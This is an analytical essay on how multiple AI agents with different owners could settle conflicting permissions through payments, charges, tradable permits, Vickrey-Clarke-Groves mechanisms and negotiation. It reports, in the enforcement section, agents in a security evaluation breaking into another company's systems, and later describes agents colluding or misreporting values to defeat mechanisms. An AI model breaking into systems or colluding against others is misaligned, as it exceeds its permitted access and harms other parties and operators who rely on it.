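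The average loss can take a very long time to fall, since halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. With the settings behind the T^(3/4) result and ten possible actions, the search for the right payments could take up about 45% of a run of a billion rounds and 10% of a run of a trillion. The paper's simulation had ten actions and lasted 5 million rounds. The same formula gives a search of over 6 million rounds for a run of that length, so the simulation must have used other settings or ended the search early. With payments, the upstream firm in the simulation moved towards the best joint action, which was level 8. The firm's own favourite was level 5, so the payment encouraged a beneficial activity instead of restraining a harmful one.

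B also keeps almost the whole gain, because it pays A just over 8, which leaves A almost no better off. A could do better by refusing every offer below 15 during the search. B would conclude that the price was about 15 and would still pay it, since stopping at 6 is worth 16 to B, and A would gain 7 in every later round. The proof rules this out by assuming that A, the upstream player, has little regret during any stretch of constant offers, so it accepts whatever pays it best at the time. The result doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, in which agents deliberately hide their values. It shows that two agents can still reach an efficient deal when they are ignorant but honest.

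### Charges that an operator learns

Earlier experiments in multi-agent reinforcement learning tested both rewards that agents give one another and charges set by a central planner. In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that observes every agent's actions and sets taxes and allowances to maximise the total reward. They compared it with LIO, a 2020 method in which agents learn to reward each other.

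One test was the Escape Room game, in which one agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The planner reached the best possible totals, which under these rules are 9 with two agents and 8 with three (the text swaps these figures). LIO came close but was less stable. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing unless somebody clears the waste, which earns nothing. In an example with five agents, one became a full-time cleaner, two picked apples full-time and two did both. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and paid the cleaner.

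These results show that a planner can learn useful charges without being given a formula for the harm, but they are weaker evidence about overlapping harms. Hua and colleagues measure an agent's externality by letting that agent depart from the best joint plan while the others follow it, and their proof that the planner learns the right tax omits the other agents' influence. Such a measurement would not include the extra damage from two factories running together.

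A more direct method adjusts the charge to the harm that each agent is currently doing. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022) proposed it, and Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*. Their model allows any number of agents, each of which can affect all the others. At every step, the operator calculates how much one more unit of an agent's activity would cost the whole group, subtracts what it would cost that agent, and moves the agent's charge part of the way towards the difference.

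In the example where two agents' total activity X does X²/4 of harm to a third, both agents start at 10 with no charge, and one more unit of activity does 10 of harm. Suppose the operator repeatedly moves the charge a quarter of the way towards the current harm from one more unit, waiting each time for the agents to adjust. The charge rises from 0 to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.4, and each agent's activity falls from 10 to 7.5, 6.25 and 5.6, approaching the best level of 5. If the operator instead moved the charge all the way each time, it would rise to 10 and the agents would stop. The harm from one more unit would then be 0, so the charge would return to 0 and the agents would go back to 10, repeating this cycle indefinitely. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore require the charge to change more slowly than the agents learn.

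If the charges stop changing, the outcome is provably efficient. The operator doesn't need to know how the agents learn. If the harm is separate from each agent's private gains, as it is here, the operator doesn't need to know those gains either. Methods that adjust charges by estimating how the equilibrium will respond need more information and can stop at an inefficient charge.

The proof assumes that each set of charges leads to only one equilibrium and that the group's total cost rises faster and faster as activity increases. A queue that grows at an increasing rate fits the second assumption, but a server that has already crashed does not, because further requests do no more harm. The charge could then fall to zero while every agent keeps flooding the server, as in the example with C's job.

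### Payments among more than two learners

The method of searching for the right payment also works with many players if they form a hierarchy. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies a tree of players in which each player's reward depends on its own action and the actions of the players directly below it. Each player can pay those below it to take particular actions, while receiving payments from the player above. If all of them learn in this way, the total reward for the whole tree approaches the best possible without a central planner.

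This model covers overlapping harms, because a player's reward can depend on any combination of its children's actions. The laundry and the factories fit the model if the factories cannot merge. The laundry would learn that it has to pay at least 3 to close A and 8 to close B, and that closing both raises its own payoff from 24 to about 29. It can compare the four combinations directly, so it does not have to divide the damage between the factories. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of children. If every player has five actions, a player with three children has 625 combinations to consider, and one with ten children has about 49 million.

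Errors also build up from one level to the next, because a player cannot learn what to pay until its children respond sensibly. The bound on regret at level d, counting from the bottom, is roughly T^(1 − 1/(2d²)). Halving the bound on average regret takes 256 times as many rounds for a player on the second level and about 262,000 times as many for one on the third. Scheid and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulated tree of 13 players, three levels and five actions. Their proof requires at least roughly 10³³ rounds for a tree of that size. The bounds are conservative and real learning may be much faster, but we can infer little from the proof about any actual deployment.

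*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* extends the two-player method to situations where an action also changes later conditions. On a server, for example, a burst of requests can leave a queue for the next minute, so a payment for restraint also has to account for later effects. The paper claims that average welfare regret still disappears over time, but its model has only one player that pays and one that receives.

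In all of these payment models, harm runs in one direction. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let every player affect every other. The users decide in advance what their agents will pay for, and the agents then learn how to act. In one example, two learning agents each end up with a payoff of 1/3 because neither cooperates. If one user offers the other's agent slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, the total payoff rises from 2/3 to 2, but it rises only to 1 if the other user makes the offer instead.

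Their results help explain what would happen on the server with two agents and h = 4. If only A made an offer, it could profit by paying B slightly more than 8 to stay at 6, but A would stay at 10, so the total would be 28 instead of 36. If both users make this offer, both agents learn to stay at 6, the payments cancel out, and each user ends with 18. Neither user gains by withdrawing the offer.

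A single user usually can't profit by paying for the efficient outcome alone. Kolumbus and colleagues show that it can exactly when the increase in the total exceeds the sum of what the other agents would require. Each agent would require the most it could get while everyone else acts efficiently, minus what it gets now. With four agents and h = 2, the total would rise by 72. Each of the other three could get 26 by going to 10 while the rest stay at 4, compared with −10 now, so together they would require 108 and the condition fails. It also fails for every larger group in this example. The condition is much easier to meet when the agents would keep to the efficient outcome once they reached it, because the user then has to promise payments but rarely has to make them.

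None of these papers proves that three or more agents that all harm one another can learn payments that lead to an efficient deal. Maheshwari and colleagues study such agents, but an operator sets the charges. Kolumbus and colleagues do too, but the users choose the payments in advance and the agents learn only how to respond. A method that also learned the payments would have to address free-riding, which does not arise in the tree because each player's action directly affects only one other player.

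Payments can also make outsiders worse off. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with two players, neither ends up worse off in equilibrium than without payments, because a player harmed by the payments could cancel them out. With more players, two of them can make a deal that hurts a third, who may have no profitable way to undo it. The loss can be large. In a common type of auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the bidder with the highest value can pay the others a little to bid zero, which leaves the seller with almost nothing. An operator that sold permissions this way could lose nearly all its revenue because of side payments between the agents.

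## How deployments of many agents can settle on permissions

When one organisation owns all the agents, it can decide what each may do. The agents do not need to pay one another, because their gains and losses end up in the same accounts. When agents have different owners, an operator can issue tradable permits, ask the agents what permissions are worth to them and charge them accordingly, or leave them to negotiate. Each of these options requires the operator to know less about gains and harms than the one before it, but relies more on the agents' honesty.

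### Rules from a single owner

With fixed permissions, the owner estimates the gains and harms, sets a limit for each agent and has the server enforce it. In the earlier four-agent example, where each unit of an agent's activity reduces the payoff of each of the other three by 2, the best limit is 4. The total payoff is then 32, compared with −40 when every agent does as it likes. A small error in the limit reduces the total only slightly, since a limit of 3 or 5 still gives 30.

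Fixed limits do worse when the agents' work changes. Suppose agent A receives urgent work, so that its gain from q units rises from 10q − q²/2 to 14q − q²/2. A should now go to 8 units while the others stay at 4, for a total of 56. Keeping everyone's limit at 4 gives a total of only 48, and raising it to 5 gives 50. To reach 56, the owner has to learn which agent's work has changed.

The owner can avoid this by giving all the agents a joint objective, in which each agent's reward is the group's total. Each agent then counts the 6 of harm that a unit of its activity does to the other three. A goes to 8 and the others stay at 4, with no limits imposed. The owner does not need to know the best levels, but it must be able to measure the total, with gains and harms in the same unit.

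A joint objective can still fail when harms overlap. In an earlier example, C's job is worth 8 but fails if either A or B floods the server, and flooding is worth 3 to each of them. If both flood, the total is 6. If only one stops, C's job still fails and the total falls to 3. If both stop, the total rises to 8. Agents that each try small changes on their own could therefore stay at 6, even though they all want the highest total. In a large group, an agent may also struggle to learn from a reward that depends mostly on the others' actions.

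Neither method accounts for harm to anyone outside the organisation unless the owner includes it. An experiment with tradable permits shows that agents that share a profit can even become better at exploiting outsiders.

### A cap with tradable permits

An operator that serves several organisations may know roughly how much total activity its server can handle, but not what a unit of activity is worth to each agent. It can fix the total, hand out or sell that many permits, and let the agents decide who uses them. In the four-agent example, it might issue 16 permits, four to each agent. When A's urgent work arrives, A buys one permit from each of the others, which leaves A with 7 and the others with 3 each. The agents' total payoff rises from 48 to 54.

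The best total, 56, would need 20 permits. After the trades, another unit of activity would be worth almost 7 to any agent and would cause only 6 in harm. An operator that knows the harm could therefore compare it with the agents' offers for an extra permit and see that it had issued too few.

Permits work badly when equal amounts of activity do unequal harm. Sixteen permits might be safe if the agents spread their requests over the day, but not if they send them all at noon. The operator could issue separate permits for each hour, but each market would then have fewer traders.

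Ng and colleagues simulated a capped market with two oil refineries. Each earns $0.20 per litre of fuel, before any pollution costs, and can make 100 million litres a day. The second emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the first at the same output. When emissions are free, both run at full capacity and together emit about 303,000 tons a day. A charge equal to the assumed harm, $190 a ton, reduces this to less than 29,000 tons.

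In the capped version, the operator auctions 15,000 one-ton permits a day in five equal lots, and the winner of each lot pays the other refinery's bid. The paper calls this cap-and-trade, but the refineries never resell their permits. When each refinery bid the full profit that a lot would bring it, the cleaner one won 9,000 permits and the other won 6,000. Together they paid $11.2 million, or about $750 a permit. The cleaner refinery produced more fuel but made less profit ($3.1 million compared with $5.3 million) because it bought the first lot, for which its rival also bid a high price.

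The refineries then learned to bid by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. When each was rewarded for its own profit, the average price fell to $100 and each made about $9 million. When they were rewarded for their joint profit, the price fell to zero. They did not communicate and could see only how many permits each held. When each was rewarded for its own profit and penalised for the other's, the price stayed high, at around $550.

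The zero price is unsurprising, since refineries that share a profit have no reason to bid against each other. The fall to $100 is more worrying because those refineries had separate interests, although prices are easy to keep low when there are only two bidders. In the zero-price run that the paper describes in detail, the refineries got the same 9,000 and 6,000 permits as before. The low price cost the seller $11.2 million but did not raise emissions or move permits to the less efficient refinery.

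A cap can thus protect the people harmed by the emissions even when the bidders collude, if the operator enforces it. But the operator can't tell from a collusive price whether the cap is right. If the harm is $190 a ton, a cap of 15,000 tons is too strict and loses about $0.7 million a day compared with the fixed charge.

### Charges based on reported values

An operator that doesn't know the right total can ask the agents. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, named after three economists, sets charges that make honest answers worthwhile. It has three steps:

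1. Before anyone acts, each agent reports how much every possible combination of the agents' actions would be worth to it.
2. The operator chooses the combination with the highest total reported value, and the agents carry it out.
3. The operator charges each agent for the loss it causes the others. This is the most that the others could have had if the operator had ignored that agent's interests, minus what they get from the chosen combination.

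An agent's report affects its charge only by changing which combination the operator chooses. The agent pays for the whole effect of that change on the others, so it does best when the operator chooses the combination that is truly best for the group, and the operator needs an honest report to identify that combination.

In the original four-agent example, the operator sets every agent at 4, which is worth 8 to each. If it ignored one agent's interests, it would stop that agent completely and set the other three at 6, worth 18 each or 54 in total. Those three actually get 24 in total, so the agent pays the difference of 30 and ends with −22. Without any deal, it would have had −10. The allocation is efficient, but the charges exceed what the agents gain from it.

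Ng and colleagues prove that no agent ends with a loss under this mechanism if every combination of actions has a value of at least zero for every agent. Mutual harm can easily break this condition. For example, an idle agent on this server loses 60 if the other three are at 10.

The operator may therefore have to compel agents to take part, which it could do by forbidding any activity by an agent that refuses. Refusing would then leave the agent with −36, so it would do better to take part and get −22. But an agent that can move to another server avoids both losses.

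Returning the money makes participation more attractive but can give agents a reason to lie. Suppose the agents can misreport only their gains, and the operator divides the 120 it collects equally among them. Each extra unit raises an agent's charge by 6, but the agent gets a quarter of this back, so the unit costs it only 4.5. Each agent then exaggerates its gain until the operator allows it 5.5 units instead of 4.

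Another method keeps honest reporting worthwhile because an agent's own report does not affect its refund. For each agent, the operator calculates how much it would have collected from the other three without that agent, which is 84 here, and refunds a quarter of that amount to the agent.

| Arrangement | Level of each agent | Payoff of each agent | Operator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | −10 | 0 |
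| Fixed limit of 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Charges without a refund | 4 | −22 | 120 |
| Charges with an equal refund | 5.5 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Charges with a refund based on the others' reports | 4 | −1 | 36 |

The agents do better here with the refund that encourages exaggeration than with the one that keeps them honest, so an operator whose main aim is to help the agents might reasonably accept some exaggeration.

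The standard charge causes a further problem when an agent starts with a permission it could sell. Suppose B can forbid a job that is worth 0.8 to A and would do B 0.6 of harm. B would suffer the harm without compensation if the job ran, and would pay 0.8 if it did not. Ng and colleagues work through an equivalent sale and find that the charge always leaves the seller worse off. Their remedy is to charge nothing when there is no deal. When there is one, A pays 0.6 and B receives 0.8, so each gains 0.2 and the operator has to add the missing 0.2. This need for outside money fits Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

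#### Pricing actions that affect the future

An action can also affect what other agents can do later. Ng and colleagues therefore have agents report values that include their expected future rewards minus expected future charges. This lets the operator set a charge for an action's later effects before any agent takes the action.

In one example, a factory produces one unit of a product in each of two periods. Two agents that value a unit at 100 and 80 are present from the start, and a third that values it at 60 arrives for the second period. The first two agents get one unit each, in either order, and each pays 60. The agent that takes the first unit makes the other wait and pay 60 to outbid the newcomer, so the first agent's payment covers this later cost.

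All the agents have to calculate their values in the same way. For example, a tunnel with room for one agent might lead to a treasure worth 100 to one agent and 90 to another. If both report these values, the first agent enters and pays 90. But if the first subtracts the expected charge and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the operator sends in the second agent even though the treasure is worth more to the first.

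The proof that honesty is an agent's best choice assumes that the other agents are honest and that all of them fully understand their environment. Agents that are still learning can only estimate their values. The reports can also be very large. For example, four agents that each choose a whole number from 0 to 10 have 14,641 possible combinations. A short formula is enough for the server example, but overlapping harms could make one hard to find.

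An operator can instead learn the charges from the agents' reported rewards. In one method that Ng and colleagues survey, the operator must first explore widely to estimate, for each agent, how well the others would have done without it.

Principals may not want an operator to learn so much about their business. Ng and colleagues describe a version that adds randomness to the operator's choice, which makes it hard to infer any one agent's report from the outcome. They also suggest adding noise to the charges, which would otherwise reveal information about every agent's values.

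### Negotiation between agents with different owners

If no operator has authority over all the agents, the agents have to make their own agreements. The best-developed part of that process is communication. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe two existing standards in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol helps agents from different developers work together. They consider such protocols necessary but insufficient, because a large market also needs reliable ways to identify and bill agents. As they describe them, neither standard determines which agent gives way when permissions conflict, so whoever controls the tool or server still has to decide.

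Tomašev and colleagues describe Agent Exchange, an early design for a platform where teams of agents compete in auctions for users' tasks, much as advertisers bid for space on a web page. Such an auction assigns tasks, but it would not by itself account for harm to agents that aren't part of the sale.

In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) built and tested an exchange for personal agents. One agent requests proposals, the others send offers, and a rule determines how long the first agent waits before deciding. In the longest test, 12 agents ran for 12 hours and exchanged 9,672 offers in 806 rounds. The delay averaged about 6 milliseconds and did not noticeably increase over time.

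These results show that the message system was stable under a light load of about 13 offers a minute, but they provide little evidence about negotiation. The agents were simple Python programs, not language models, and Lorenzoni and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agreements. In the two-minute tests of the strictest rule, which makes the first agent wait for every offer, the agents accepted no offers. In the two-hour tests, the average delay was shorter under the strictest rule (6.0 milliseconds) than under the medium one (8.4 milliseconds), contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that stricter rules increase delays.

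#### Krier's proposal for bargaining at scale

The most ambitious proposal is Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Governments now settle many conflicts with general rules. Krier expects AI agents to make bargaining so cheap that people could settle many of these conflicts by private agreement instead. Each person would have an agent that knew their preferences and negotiated for them.

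In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma charges diesel trucks a high price to enter the family's street. A delivery company's agent compares this price with the cost of another route and either pays or reroutes its truck. If a neighbour in labour has to reach a hospital quickly, the other agents drop their prices to zero or even pay to clear the way.

Bargaining is harder when a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, since any of them could demand an enormous payment. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that honesty is the best choice because an inflated figure could make the deal fail and would not increase the owner's payment, which is the same for everyone.

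That argument fails for the owner whose figure sets the price. Suppose nine owners would accept $1,000 each and the tenth would accept $5,000. A common payment has to be $5,000 to satisfy all ten. If the tenth owner claims $6,000 and the developer still agrees, everyone receives $6,000. Even if every owner is honest, the developer pays $50,000 to cover losses of $14,000, so some worthwhile projects would not go ahead.

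Krier adds two safeguards. First, owners who repeatedly name very high figures would lose voting weight or pay a regular tax on the value they claim. Second, a group that blocks a project would have to compensate everyone who loses by its decision, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. This second safeguard replaces the owners' simple right to refuse with a liability rule, so somebody has to estimate what the others lose.

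### Who enforces the result

Krier expects automatic payments held in escrow and agents' reputations to enforce many small agreements, but he still wants courts to enforce contracts. If a trucking company's agent agrees to a fee and the company refuses to pay, a neutral authority has to make it pay. He also wants the state to ban actions that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen.

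Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can force powerful agents to follow their mechanism unless the agents operate in an environment built for it. The simpler methods have the same weakness, since a limit or a permit has no effect on an agent that can get round it. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI was running in a security evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. Operators therefore cannot assume that agents will keep to their permissions.

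Tomašev and colleagues propose enforcing rules by identifying agents and excluding violators. A marketplace could issue an agent a digitally signed certificate showing that it had completed earlier deals, and future partners could check the signature. Regulators could withdraw certificates from agents that broke the rules, and might make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Other AI systems would monitor transactions that happen too fast for people to follow. Exclusion deters only agents that expect to need the market again, and a certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it.

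The operator may break its promises too. Krier discusses what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem problem: a ruler cannot make a binding promise not to abuse power later, because nobody can enforce it against the ruler. A private operator is in a similar position if it can withdraw permissions whenever it likes. An agent that has paid for a year's permits may lose them after a week, and agents that foresee this will pay less. Courts can help when the operator has signed a contract with the agents' principals. Krier also recommends public records, which make broken promises easier to see.

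### Whether wealthier principals buy the permissions

Permits and charges both give more permissions to agents that offer more money. If two principals would benefit equally from a faster job, but one is rich and would pay $100 while the other would pay $5, a market treats the rich principal's benefit as 20 times as large.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data or priority. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets would stop rich users from outbidding poor ones, as long as users could not buy more of the currency elsewhere.

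However, equal budgets do not ensure an efficient allocation. Suppose each of two users has 100 credits. One has a single trivial job and bids all 100 on it, while the other has ten urgent jobs and bids 10 on each. The trivial job gets whichever time slot its user chooses. The credits measure how important a job is compared with the same user's other jobs, not how much the user gains from it.

Dworkin's test also does not account for the harm that one agent's purchases do to others. An agent that works only at night may not want another agent's permission to run a huge job at 2 a.m., so it envies nobody, but that job can still ruin the first agent's work. To prevent this, the auction would have to let agents bid against other agents' permissions as well as for their own.

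Tomašev and colleagues recognise two other problems. More capable agents may use the same budget more effectively, and they cite early studies in which stronger models negotiated better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or do not want one to represent them, would be left out.

Krier accepts that wealth affects bargaining even when bargaining costs almost nothing. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. Krier proposes public funding so that everyone has at least a basic agent, and equal votes instead of payments for decisions about a community's values. He would start from existing legal rights and let democratic governments change them. This leaves the largest question about distribution to politics. Agents would also have to distinguish issues that can be settled by payment from those that need a vote, and people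 may disagree about that too.

### Whether agents report their principals' values

A mechanism that makes honesty worthwhile ensures only that an agent reports the values it acts on, which may differ from its principal's. Suppose that in the four-agent example, A's agent mistakenly reports a gain of 13q − q²/2 instead of 10q − q²/2. The operator then raises A's level from 4 to 7 and its charge from 30 to 48. A's principal ends with −26.5 instead of −22. Each of the other agents loses 6 because of A's extra activity, while the operator collects an extra 18 from A. So the other agents bear much of the loss from the mistake unless the operator passes the money on to them.

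According to Hadfield and Koh, market prices still reflect what people want despite such errors if there are many buyers, each with little influence on the price, and their agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Agents built on the same model may not meet these conditions, because they could all make the same mistake. An outsider might also manipulate them.

A principal may want its agent to have different values from its own. Hadfield and Koh point out that a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal often gets better terms, and that a principal can choose an AI agent's goals more freely than a human representative's. If every principal chooses a tougher agent for this reason, the agents may refuse deals that all their principals would have liked. An operator cannot fix this by checking that the agents follow their instructions, because the instructions cause the refusals.

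Agents also work under rules that their users did not write. Krier describes an agent as serving its user within limits set first by the law and then by the company that provides it. He expects competition to favour providers whose agents serve their users well. That may happen when users can tell that an agent has given them a bad deal, but it is less likely with thousands of tiny agreements about server time that no user reads.

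### People and agents that take no part

A mechanism that relies on reports doesn't count harm to anyone who makes no report. If the fourth agent on the server is not registered, the operator sets the other three at 6, the best level for those three. They then do 36 of harm to the fourth agent, which the operator's calculation leaves out. Negotiated agreements also leave out harm to anyone who takes no part in the negotiation.

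Krier expects AI agents to reduce this problem. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price. This would help residents who had a right to clean air but might not otherwise have organised in time. If the factory had the right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it to stop, and free-riding would remain a problem however fast their agents were. Future residents would have no agents in the coalition.

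Someone can also distort the result by registering too many agents. Tomašev and colleagues discuss attacks in which one person creates many false identities to claim a larger share of a common resource. They suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. Such proof suits a system that gives each person an equal allowance, but it would be less useful on a server where one company may legitimately run many agents.

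#### Agents that collude

Two agents can defeat the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism if they lie together. In the earlier example, C's job is worth 8 and fails if either A or B floods the server. If everyone reports honestly, the operator protects C's job. If only A lies, claiming that flooding is worth 10 to it instead of 3, the operator lets it flood and charges it 5, so A loses 2. But if A and B both claim 10, neither pays anything. Each one's claim is enough to outweigh C's 8 without the other's, so the operator calculates that neither has made the others worse off. A and B each gain 3, and C loses its job. One principal could do the same by registering two agents under different names.

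Ng and colleagues describe a variation, based on work by Csóka and others, that prevents this. The operator starts with its own estimate of each agent's values. Whenever an agent's report changes the expected outcome, that agent compensates those who lose and collects from those who gain, so the payments add up to zero. An honest agent can expect the same payoff whatever the others report, and these guaranteed payoffs add up to the highest possible total. Lying can neither raise that total nor reduce the honest agents' shares, so liars cannot gain as a group. In the example, C would still receive 8, but the total after flooding is only 6, so A and B would lose 2 between them.

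The weakness of this variation is that the operator has to estimate every agent's values in advance, which the original mechanism avoids.

Agents can also learn to collude without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments and a study of real markets in which independent pricing programs kept prices above the competitive level. One possible explanation is that the programs stop trying other prices too early to find that a lower one would earn more. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that one company could sell agents to several competitors and design them to keep prices high together. The competitors would not have to communicate, and the customers paying the higher prices would have no part in the arrangement.
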